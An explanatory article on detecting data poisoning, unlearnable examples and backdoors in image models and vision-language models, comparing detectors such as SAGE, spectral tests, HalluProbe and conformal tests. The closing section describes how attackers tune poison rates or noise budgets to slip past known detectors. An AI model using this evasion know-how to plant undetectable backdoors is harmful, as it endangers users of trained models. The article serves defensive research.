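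Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the trainer does with the flagged images. Deleting them all removes nearly all the poison and only about 0.1% of the collection, which is worthwhile. Banning everyone who uploaded one would be unjust about ten times out of eleven. Sorting the flagged images by eye would not help much, because human inspectors miss most clean-label poison. A second detector might help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 98 altered images and one clean image would be flagged by both. Detectors trained on similar examples probably make similar mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

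Some papers report no false alarms, including LightShed, which reports a 99.98% detection rate for Nightshade. Finding no false alarms in n clean images shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability that all n images pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean test images could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, it would flag 3,000 clean images in the collection of one million, and only about 3% of the flagged images would be altered. For at least half of them to be altered, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01% or lower, and showing that takes 30,000 clean test images without a single false alarm. The test images also have to resemble the ones in the collection, because a detector that never flags photographs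 might still flag scans or screenshots.

### Datasets that are too easy to learn

Unlearnable examples work because the noise is easier for a network to learn than the picture. To detect them, Zhu, Yu and Gao (*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, 2023) train a model that is too simple to learn much from ordinary photographs, and flag the dataset if the model labels more than 70% of its training images correctly. The model is either a linear classifier or a two-layer network. The two-layer network is the safer choice because random crops and flips can break up the pattern that a linear classifier relies on. A three-layer network would not work because it fits clean photographs too well.

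Their other test holds back part of the dataset and shifts every pixel value in the rest up or down by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They train a ResNet-18 on these much lighter or darker images and measure its accuracy on the unshifted, held-back images. Accuracy is low for a clean dataset because what the network learns about the content carries over badly. Planted patterns carry over well, probably because they consist of differences between pixels, which a uniform shift preserves.

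The table gives the training accuracy of the simple models, and the accuracy on held-back images in the shift test with 0.5 subtracted.

| Images | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two-layer | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two-layer | CIFAR-10, shift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 31.71% | 26.52% | 49.08% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 99.99% | 99.77% | 99.37% | 83.94% | 97.85% |
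| Error-maximising noise | 82.48% | 97.52% | 37.41% | 83.34% | 99.96% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.49% | 99.41% | 40.25% | 89.94% | 99.10% |

Neither test needs a clean copy of the images or any knowledge of the noise. The tester does need to know roughly how well a simple model performs on ordinary images of the same kind, and this varies. The two-layer network fitted 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10 but only 7.24% of clean Tiny-ImageNet. A linear classifier gets roughly nine in ten handwritten digits right, so a limit of 70% would flag a perfectly clean collection of digits. None of the three clean datasets that Zhu, Yu and Gao tried went over the limit, but with three trials that shows only a false-alarm rate below about 63%. (The 3/n shortcut works only for larger n.)

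The shift test is less effective when noise covers only part of the dataset. With noise on 60% of CIFAR-10, accuracy in the shift test was between 73% and 79%, so the test detected all five kinds of noise tried. With noise on 20%, four of the five gave between 51% and 58%, not far from the 49% for clean images. Protected images that make up a small share of a scraped dataset are therefore hard to detect with this test, and 500 poisoned images among 50,000 would be even harder to detect.

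Later results also cast doubt on the claim that a two-layer network can expose every kind of noise. In their study of mutual information, Zhu and colleagues trained one on adversarial poisons, and it classified 55.78% of clean test images correctly, compared with 56.15% when trained on clean images. If the network had relied on the noise to fit the poisoned images, it should have done much worse. They also found that a linear classifier separates images with adversarial poisons or autoregressive noise about as badly as it separates clean ones.

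Differences in augmentation may explain the conflict. When Zhu, Yu and Gao used the strong random cropping and recolouring of contrastive learning, their two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 and 27.27% of the images with robust noise, too small a difference to distinguish the two. A tester should try several training recipes before concluding that a dataset is clean. The shift test may be more reliable here, since it gave over 90% accuracy on autoregressive noise.

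### Looking inside a trained model for the poison

Targeted poisoning and backdoors usually alter too few images for a test of the whole dataset to detect. Several older detection methods train a network on the suspect data and then examine its internal outputs, class by class.

A spectral test finds the direction in which the network's outputs for a class vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it from the class average. Suppose 10% of a class's images carry a trigger that moves their outputs by 5 units in one direction, and the outputs otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction. The trigger raises the variance in its own direction to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25, so that direction stands out. Along it, the poisoned images lie on average 4.5 units from the class average, and the clean ones 0.5. If only 1% of the images carry the trigger, the variance in that direction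 is about 1.25. Natural variance differs a lot between directions in a real network, so the test could easily miss a rise that small.

SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method by first rescaling the outputs so that natural variation is about equal in all directions. To do this, it uses estimates of the average and spread that a few outliers cannot distort much. Activation clustering splits the outputs of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. These methods need no clean images and no knowledge of the trigger, but they assume that poisoned images produce outputs distinct from those of the rest of their class.

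Han and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with four clean-label backdoors, each of which altered 10% of one class. Narcissus optimises its trigger, while the three Wicked Oddities variants use fixed triggers and carefully select which images to poison. The table shows the share of triggered test images that received the attacker's label after each defence, including SAGE, the researchers' own method.

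| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one attack but had no effect on the other three, so a defense's success against a familiar attack is weak evidence that it will stop the next one. A low attack success rate can also be misleading. FLARE, which examines all the layers of the network, reduced every attack's success rate to about 10% or below, but it discarded so much clean data that the final model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

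### Comparing images with a few verified ones

SAGE compares every training image with a small set that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10 the set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image into a list of features, and the score of a suspect image is

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

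Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the suspect and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. If τ is 13 and a suspect has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images, the score is 0.83 and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity to the clean images were 0.75, the score would be 0.41 and SAGE would keep the image.

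The method fits nothing to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit them. Against feature collision, the bullseye polytope and gradient matching, it found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisons on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, gradient matching had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. EPIC, another defence, drops images whose gradients are isolated from the others'. At 8/255 it removed 19,405 images, 39% of the training set, but only 58 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 194. The attack's success rate still fell from 75% to 10%, so a falling success rate does not prove that a defence has found the poison.

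SAGE also removed 272 to 506 clean images per run, or about 0.5% to 1% of them. That is tolerable when 1% of the data is poisoned. At the same removal rate, it would flag 5,000 to 10,000 clean images in the collection with 100 altered images in a million, so at best about 2% of the flagged images would be altered.

Getting confirmed poisons may be the larger obstacle. The researchers made the poisons themselves, so they knew where to find two. A trainer who inspects images at random would have to check about 200 on average to find two if 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 20,000 if 100 images in a million are. Each check also has to be slow and careful. The choice of clean examples matters too. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 in the same experiment with balanced examples.

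### Testing the model itself

The simplest way to check whether a model was trained on unlearnable examples is to test it on clean images from another source. Held-back images from the same dataset do not work, because they carry the noise too and the network does well on them. Very few clean images are needed. Given 20, a network with a true accuracy of 20% gets ten or more right only about 0.3% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 94% almost always does.

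Backdoors are harder, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. HalluProbe, the method of Guo and colleagues, looks for a backdoor in a vision-language model without the trigger or the training data. It relies on the model's raised tendency to produce the attacker's word, which visible content normally hides. To weaken the visible content, the tester adds heavy noise to an ordinary photograph, and then computes a new score for each possible next word:

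$$\ell_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{noisy}}(w) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{clear}}(w)$$

Each ℓ is the model's score for the word w, given the noisy or the clear photograph. Suppose λ is 1 and the photograph shows a skier. If "skier" scores 8 on the clear photograph and 4 on the noisy one, its new score is 2 × 4 − 8 = 0. If "dog" scores 1 and 3, its new score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the model describes a dog on skis. The tester does this for 100 photographs and collects the words that appear in these descriptions but not in descriptions generated to suppress such errors. In a clean model these words vary. If one word is clearly more common than the next most common, HalluProbe reports a backdoor.

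Guo and colleagues tested detection on three models and six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies for each combination. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%, and one or two of the 24 clean copies raised a false alarm in each combination. If one in 100 models on a public site had a backdoor, then with a false-alarm rate of 6%, only about one flagged model in seven would have one. The tester needs full access to the model's parameters and outputs, and some known backdoored models to set the threshold. The main tests cover attacks that change the text paired with a picture, so they do not show how well the method finds clean-label backdoors.

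### Undoing the change without finding it

A trainer who can easily clean every image has less need to know which ones are altered. The main concern is then how much cleaning harms the unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues measured this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. D-VAE is a purifier built on an autoencoder, and AVA is one built on a diffusion model. The last column is for the noise the researchers designed to lower mutual information.

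| Treatment | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise | Noise of Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 24.17% | 17.41% | 9.95% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 83.12% | 82.94% | 82.83% | 81.93% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 88.17% | 86.30% | 88.41% | 84.99% |
| AVA | 89.15% | 86.62% | 88.38% | 86.18% |
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 91.42% | 91.11% | 84.86% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 89.77% | 84.29% | 89.81% | 31.79% |

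Strong compression lowers accuracy by 11 points when the training data is clean, while D-VAE lowers it by about one. If a trainer is worried only about error-minimising noise on the whole dataset, using D-VAE raises expected accuracy whenever the chance of such noise is above about 2%, so the trainer does not need to detect the noise first.

A defense may not need to remove all of the hidden poison. On Tiny-ImageNet, Han and colleagues removed an average of only 126 of 250 bullseye-polytope poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. That is a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials, so the evidence is weak.

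### Must an effective manipulation be detectable?

There is a tempting argument that no manipulation can be both effective and undetectable:

1. A manipulation is effective only if a model trained on the altered data behaves differently from one trained on clean data.
2. Somebody who compares the two models can observe the difference.
3. Therefore every effective manipulation is detectable.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) give a rigorous method for detecting data poisoning in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They use conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible labels. Each label's p-value is roughly the share of reference examples that fit the model at least as poorly as the input does with that label. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε. If the data are exchangeable,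 meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

The tester trains one model on a dataset known to be clean and another on the suspect version, and flags an input if the two models' prediction sets share no label. Suppose the clean model gives p-values of 0.02 for "frog", 0.60 for "aeroplane" and 0.10 for "ship", and the suspect model gives 0.70, 0.03 and 0.04. If each set contains the labels with p-values above ε = 0.05, the clean model's set is "aeroplane" and "ship" and the suspect model's is only "frog", so the test flags the input.

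If the two datasets are exchangeable and independent, both sets contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)². Empty overlaps therefore occur at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of the time, or 9.75% at ε = 0.05. Esfandiari and colleagues define an attack as effective when the poisoned model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it, so an effective attack always produces an empty overlap. The result holds for any perturbation and for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

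That generality comes from the definition, which already says that the two models confidently disagree. The hard part is being able to make the comparison, and there the proof takes a lot for granted:

- The tester has a clean version of the dataset. This suits a maintainer who checks updates to a collection that was once clean, but no such version exists for freshly scraped pictures.
- The tester runs the comparison on the right input. The test flags inputs to the model and does not identify the altered training images. If the poison affects one photograph of an aeroplane, the models may agree on every other picture.
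- The attack changes existing items. Attacks that add new ones fall outside the main definition, as do attacks that mislead the model without making it confident.
- The suspect version has no other important changes. Corrected labels or a new kind of photograph could also make the models disagree, so a flag is not proof of poisoning.

Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 triggered and 500 clean images for a CIFAR-10 backdoor that used a visible patch as its trigger. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, their test missed 1.4% of the triggered images and flagged 1.0% of the clean ones. They also trained 100 pairs of models to test gradient matching. The attack succeeded in 35 pairs, and the test missed 9% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. A clean-label attack is therefore detectable when the tester has a clean copy of the data and knows which image to examine. A defender who did not know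 the target would have to keep both models and compare them on every input.

Zhu, Yu and Gao prove a different kind of result, which needs no clean copy. They show that a dataset becomes linearly separable if every image in a class gets the same random pattern, with each value moved up or down by ε. With N images, C classes and d values per image, this happens with probability at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

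For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the theorem's formula gives a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the guarantee reaches 95% only when each image has about 307,000 values, roughly a colour photograph of 320 by 320 pixels. In practice, the patterns were easy to detect in small images too. A linear classifier built from the ten patterns correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. But the theorem covers only random patterns shared by a class, and other kinds of noise evade the linear test better.

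### Attackers who know the detector

Nearly all these figures describe attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang study attacks that are designed to evade defences in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2022). Sanitisation means filtering suspicious points out of the data before training. An attacker who knows the filter can search for poisons that pass it, for example by placing them close together if the filter looks for isolated points.

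That trick would make the poisons easier for SAGE to detect, because SAGE works best when unverified poisons resemble the verified ones. Han and colleagues expect an attacker to do the opposite and make the poisons as varied as possible, which would weaken each one somewhat. They also discuss poisons computed so that their extracted features are closer to those of clean images, but argue that an attacker has no access to the extractor's parameters and cannot know which images the expert will verify. The second point is stronger, because an attacker could train a similar extractor on CIFAR-100 in about half an hour and hope that the poison transfers. Han and colleagues tested none of these strategies, so the high detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the defence.

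An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by poisoning fewer images, but in the patch experiments of Esfandiari and colleagues, this made the backdoor less reliable. The researchers patched a new random sample of images in each pass through the data, so even the lowest rate, about one image per pass, added up over 200 passes. The last column is the attack's success rate minus the share of triggered images that the test flagged. It gives a lower limit on how often the attack both worked and went unnoticed. The limit is rough because the two figures come from different test images.

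| Share of data poisoned | Attack success | Missed by the test | Worked and went unnoticed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 68.95% | 48.0% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 97.57% | 6.4% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 1.4% | 1% |

The weakest attack is the hardest to detect with this test. An attacker who can try repeatedly therefore has reason to use a rate near the bottom of the table, but one who needs every attempt to work will choose a higher rate.

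Owners of unlearnable images face a similar choice, although they have less reason to hide. Zhu, Yu and Gao's test detects the noise if a linear classifier can fit more than 70% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, reducing the budget of robust error-minimising noise from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered the share fitted from 78.49% to 69.03%, just enough to avoid detection. The test still detected plain error-minimising noise at 1/255, where the classifier fitted 76.63%.

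Defenders mostly benefit from the passage of time, because they can run each new detector on a stored dataset. A trainer who keeps cloaked photographs has a similar advantage. But an attacker may need to go undetected for only a few months, since a model that a company trained and released before the detector existed keeps its backdoor until somebody retrains or repairs it.
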